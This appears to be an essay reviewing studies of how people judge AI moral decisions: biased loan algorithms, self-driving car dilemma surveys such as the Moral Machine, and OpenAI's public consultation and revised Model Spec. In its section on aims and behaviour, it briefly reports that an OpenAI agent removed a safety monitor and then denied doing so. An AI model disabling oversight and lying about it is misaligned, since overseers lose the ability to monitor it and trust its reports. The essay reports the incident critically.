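Explaining an AI's bias may further reduce people's outrage at its discrimination. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder of the University of Zurich. Their 310 participants, most of them students in Switzerland, read about a bank that gave lower ratings to loan applicants with foreign-sounding names. People were less outraged when an AI had given the ratings than when an employee had. They were even more lenient after reading that the AI had learned from decades of data from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less. Regulators who require banks to explain their algorithms presumably hope to make the banks more accountable, but this kind of explanation can also lead people to excuse the discrimination.

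The common belief that machines are cold could make people more forgiving of them. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people partly excused an AI's utilitarian decision if they had been led to see the AI as cold and detached, but judged the same decision more harshly if they had expected it to have high moral standards. This fits the British finding that people trusted an adviser less when its advice surprised them. Someone who expects a machine to be ruthless may treat a ruthless decision as normal and see no reason to report it.

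The experiments on revenge suggest that victims' anger will make up for some of the missing outrage, since people do get angry when a machine makes them an unfair offer. But those people can see that the offer is unfair, while a woman rejected by a hiring algorithm usually can't tell whether it treated men differently. Auditors, journalists and regulators can find the pattern by comparing thousands of applications, but they are onlookers, like the participants who were less outraged by the algorithm.

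## Self-driving cars, model specifications and the public's choice of values

Anyone who asks the public which values a machine should have must first describe the machine. That description can fix assumptions before anyone answers, such as what the machine knows about the people in danger and which options it has. Researchers have asked huge numbers of people such questions about self-driving cars, whose makers must decide in advance what a car will do when it can't avoid killing someone. More recently, a chatbot developer asked the public how its models should behave.

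### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans about cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how carmakers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

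Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer is safest in a car that protects its passengers.

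A government could require all self-driving cars to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that idea too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. The rule might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that the rule would prevent another 100. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused.

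Participants in the first survey also predicted how carmakers would program their cars. About two thirds thought carmakers would program them to minimise deaths, with a median rating of 70, compared with 85 for what carmakers *should* do. People therefore expected cars to be less utilitarian than they wanted them to be, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread fear that machines will be ruthlessly calculating. This doesn't contradict the studies in which people expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans, because the survey included no prediction about human drivers. Participants may also have been thinking about the carmakers. Someone who knows that customers want to protect their families can guess which cars will sell without any beliefs about what a car thinks or feels.

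### A car that knows who everyone is

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions through a website in ten languages. Visitors chose whether a self-driving car that was about to crash should swerve or stay on course. In one case, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

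Someone who saves the passengers in that example might do so because of the boy's age or because the pedestrians are breaking the law, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. The researchers therefore varied nine factors in different combinations and used conjoint analysis, which estimates the weight of each factor from many choices. Besides age and lawfulness, the factors included the number of characters, their gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were humans or pets.

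The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing older ones, which corresponds to saving the younger group about three times out of four in a straight choice between the two. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included most of Latin America. The visitors had chosen to take part, so they didn't necessarily represent their countries.

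Awad and colleagues compared these preferences with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017. The rules put human life above animal life, as most visitors did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. The researchers warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child in such a dilemma, though they did not argue that governments should simply follow the public.

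The format assumes that the car can tell an executive from a homeless person and can predict who will die whichever way it steers, so the only thing left to decide is whose lives matter more. Visitors could not reply that a car shouldn't detect social status. Such questions may encourage people to picture AI as a calculator with perfect information, although the experiment didn't test whether they do.

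### A third option

Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine could not reveal a preference for equality because it forced people to choose between groups. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. About half of the participants could also choose to treat both groups equally.

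Without the option of equal treatment, the answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine. With it, most people chose equal treatment on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. The change was greatest for gender. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could.

The first of those figures seems inconsistent with the Moral Machine, which found only a weak preference for saving women. Both results make sense if most people treat gender as a tie-breaker. When two groups differ only in gender, a very slight preference shared by most people is enough to produce a large majority. It has little effect when the groups also differ in age or number.

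Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. "Killing children and elderly people indiscriminately" would describe equal treatment just as accurately but sound much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to save people who were obeying the law. Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

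The reply also presents unpublished data from 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant that the car should ignore the factor. It was the most common setting for gender and fitness but not for age, where visitors still leaned clearly towards saving the young. Social status was the only factor on which visitors' slider settings disagreed with their choices. They favoured high-status characters in their choices but equal treatment on the slider.

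These data weaken Bigman and Gray's conclusion about age, but they aren't conclusive. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have drawn answers towards the forced-choice results. Awad and colleagues checked for this by analysing only the sliders people had moved, but people often move a slider too little from its starting point. Visitors had also just made 13 decisions in which they had to save one group and kill the other.

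In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as how many people are in danger, to one that also considers age, gender and status. The second option grouped these personal features together, so neither option suited people who wanted the car to prioritize children but not the rich.

The preference for saving more lives held in every version of the question. Many people apparently want a car that counts lives without ranking them, much like the impartial, "cold" decision-maker that some people praise and others fear. Their answers don't show that they consider such a car unfeeling, or that they would want it to decide this way for that reason.

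### When the driver is the one who dies

Visitors' choices in the Moral Machine also don't show whether people would judge a human driver differently. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, compared judgments of human drivers and driving systems in China. Participants read about either a driver called Mr. Y or a driving system called X that drove just as well. In both versions, the car is hit from behind by another car and is about to run over two pedestrians.

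In the first experiment, which had 254 participants, swerving would kill one other pedestrian. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was acceptable for the agent to decide, giving Mr. Y an average of 3.5 and X an average of 2.7. Once they knew the outcome, they gave higher ratings to agents that had saved the two pedestrians (3.5) than to agents that had stayed on course (2.2). This preference held for both Mr. Y and X.

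In the second experiment, with 269 people, swerving would send the car over a cliff and kill the driver. Participants now reacted differently to the same choice depending on who made it. Mr. Y's average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.9 when he stayed on course and killed the two pedestrians, while X's rose from 2.2 to 2.8 when it did the same. Participants felt more gratitude towards X than towards Mr. Y for saving the driver, and more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards X for sacrificing him.

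Dong and colleagues infer that people had expected the AI to be utilitarian and were pleasantly surprised when it spared the driver. But they did not ask participants what they expected, and there is a simpler explanation. Mr. Y is the driver, so he gives up his own life if he drives off the cliff and saves himself at the cost of two others if he stays on course. X, the AI, kills or protects somebody else. People could admire a man for sacrificing himself and object to a machine that sacrifices its passenger, even if they thought the two had identical minds. The researchers also suggest that people may want a car to protect its owner, which doesn't depend on what the car feels either.

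The assumption about machines is easier to find in the researchers' discussion than in the participants' answers. Dong and colleagues write that self-driving cars should, objectively, be "rational and ruthless", and use this idea to explain why people were afraid. This explanation may be right, but the experiments did not test it.

### Asking the public about chatbots

Chatbot designers have to settle many more questions than carmakers, and few of those questions involve deaths. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

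Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and, without reading the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each. The requests were chosen because people might disagree about the right response. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

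The 80% figure depends on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. If the model filled gaps in the Spec with what people usually like, the Spec would look more popular than it is.

OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included guidelines on political content. OpenAI was less willing to change principles that ranked higher in the Spec, so the public had less influence over the most basic rules. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had asked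 around 1,000 people to review proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

People who rank a chatbot's real answers can see what it would say, so they have less need to guess what kind of mind is behind it than people choosing who dies in an imaginary crash. But ranking answers hides conflicts between values. OpenAI gives the example of people who judged erotic content without weighing it against children's safety. A person might also approve of frank answers in one conversation and careful ones in another without having to say which matters more.

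### Five values for GPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, built around five values. The new version starts with what the model should care about in its work, whereas the earlier *Model Spec* (2025) opened with goals for the company, including preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The explanations below follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

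| Value | What OpenAI means by it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Keeping within firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves |
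| Care | Attending to the people affected, following social norms and doing reliable work |

OpenAI pairs the consequences of an action with limits that the model must respect, so even harm minimisation, the closest it comes to utilitarianism, is not purely utilitarian. The company also calls faithfulness to human intent, not harm minimisation, the foundation of its approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that decides in private what a person "really" wants or what society should choose. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as his decision.

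The document also doesn't require the model to feel anything. OpenAI defines care by conduct, so a model could meet the definition without sympathy for the people it helps. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI removed earlier instructions to love humanity and be curious, apparently because it saw them as matters of style, and he thinks this was a mistake. A reader who already pictures AI as cold might take the deletion as confirmation. But a developer can instruct a model to attend to people's circumstances without mentioning love, and an instruction to love humanity doesn't make a model feel love.

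The list also doesn't settle the hardest choices. Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of the five values, that the values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers. To know whether a model will put a user's wishes ahead of a stranger's safety, people need to know which value takes priority. A survey that asked people whether they approved of honesty and care would have the same weakness.

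Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a comparable document that it calls a constitution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), describes it as a set of written principles meant to guide the model and make its values more transparent. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on deontological principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Counting lives isn't the main consideration in either approach, so in the footbridge case both kinds of model might refuse to push the man, the first because a rule forbids killing and the second because a decent person wouldn't do it.

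### Aims and behaviour

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls the document a "north star" for intended behaviour and admits that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Constantin (2026) gives an example in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That is a failure of honesty and of respect for human oversight, and a person could worry about it without believing that the agent was cold or cared only about totals.

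AI models don't always behave as their developers intend. For example, probably no developer set out to produce the preference for inaction that researchers found in older models. People who expect AI to sacrifice individuals for the greater good are wrong about what these two companies say they want, but quoting the documents can't refute them, because their expectation is about what the models will do.

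### Do folk theories distort the debate?

The dispute over the Moral Machine shows that the format and wording of a question can change which values the public seems to want. It is plausible that people also reject or demand certain values because they imagine an unfeeling calculator, but the surveys of drivers and chatbot users described here don't establish this. They did not measure how much feeling each participant thought the machine had and test whether this changed the values they wanted it to have.

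In one survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people about either a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save pedestrians. Participants considered the sacrifice about equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70 out of 100. If people wanted an unfeeling machine to have different values from a human driver, we might expect these ratings to differ.

However, participants were more willing to have the law enforce the sacrifice for algorithms than for humans, although average support stayed below the midpoint in every case. Perhaps they thought that a machine would feel no fear or reluctance. But their reasons might equally have had nothing to do with whether the car feels. They might have thought it cruel to order a person to die, or pointless, since a driver with half a second to live is unlikely to be thinking about the law, whereas a government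 can inspect a car's program before the car leaves the factory.

Folk theories could also affect how people understand the documents. A newspaper reader who sees that OpenAI wants its models to "minimise harm" may think of a car that minimises deaths, and miss the firm limits that come with the phrase. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same passage from the Spec, but randomly assign them to read that the model either calculates outcomes without emotion or simply follows the Spec. They would then ask participants what the model would do in several conflicts and whether they would want it to have these values. If the first description led people both to expect more sacrifices and to reject the values more often, the result would directly support the claim.

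### Reasons to be wary of a calculating machine

Even if people do picture AI as a calculator, some of their caution is reasonable. In the surveys about cars, the outcome of each choice was certain, but Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that real cars will have to deal with uncertainty. Suppose a car can save *n* pedestrians by driving its only passenger off a cliff, and *p* is the probability that the pedestrians are really there. Swerving saves *np* lives on average and kills one person, so it reduces expected deaths whenever *p* is greater than 1/*n*. To minimize expected deaths, a car that detects what look like ten people should swerve even if there is only a 15% chance that they are not shadows. It would save an average of 1.5 lives for each passenger it killed, but in 85 of every 100 such cases the passenger would die without saving anyone.

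That is the result if the car's estimates are correct. If the true probability were 5%, the same policy would kill two passengers for every pedestrian it saved. A carmaker could also install the same mistaken estimate in a million cars, whereas a million human drivers would make different mistakes. People who would rather have a car that brakes and stays in its lane may doubt that its calculations are accurate enough to justify killing someone.

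OpenAI shows similar caution in its own document. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it tells the model not to replace people's decisions with its own judgment. He reports that the model must also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. A member of the public who wants the same restrictions isn't necessarily confused about how AI works.

This defence gives people a reason to ask how reliable the machine is and who can stop it, but not to assume that it will choose the sacrifice or that feelings would make it safer, since a car that felt horror at killing its passenger would still have to detect whether anyone was on the road.
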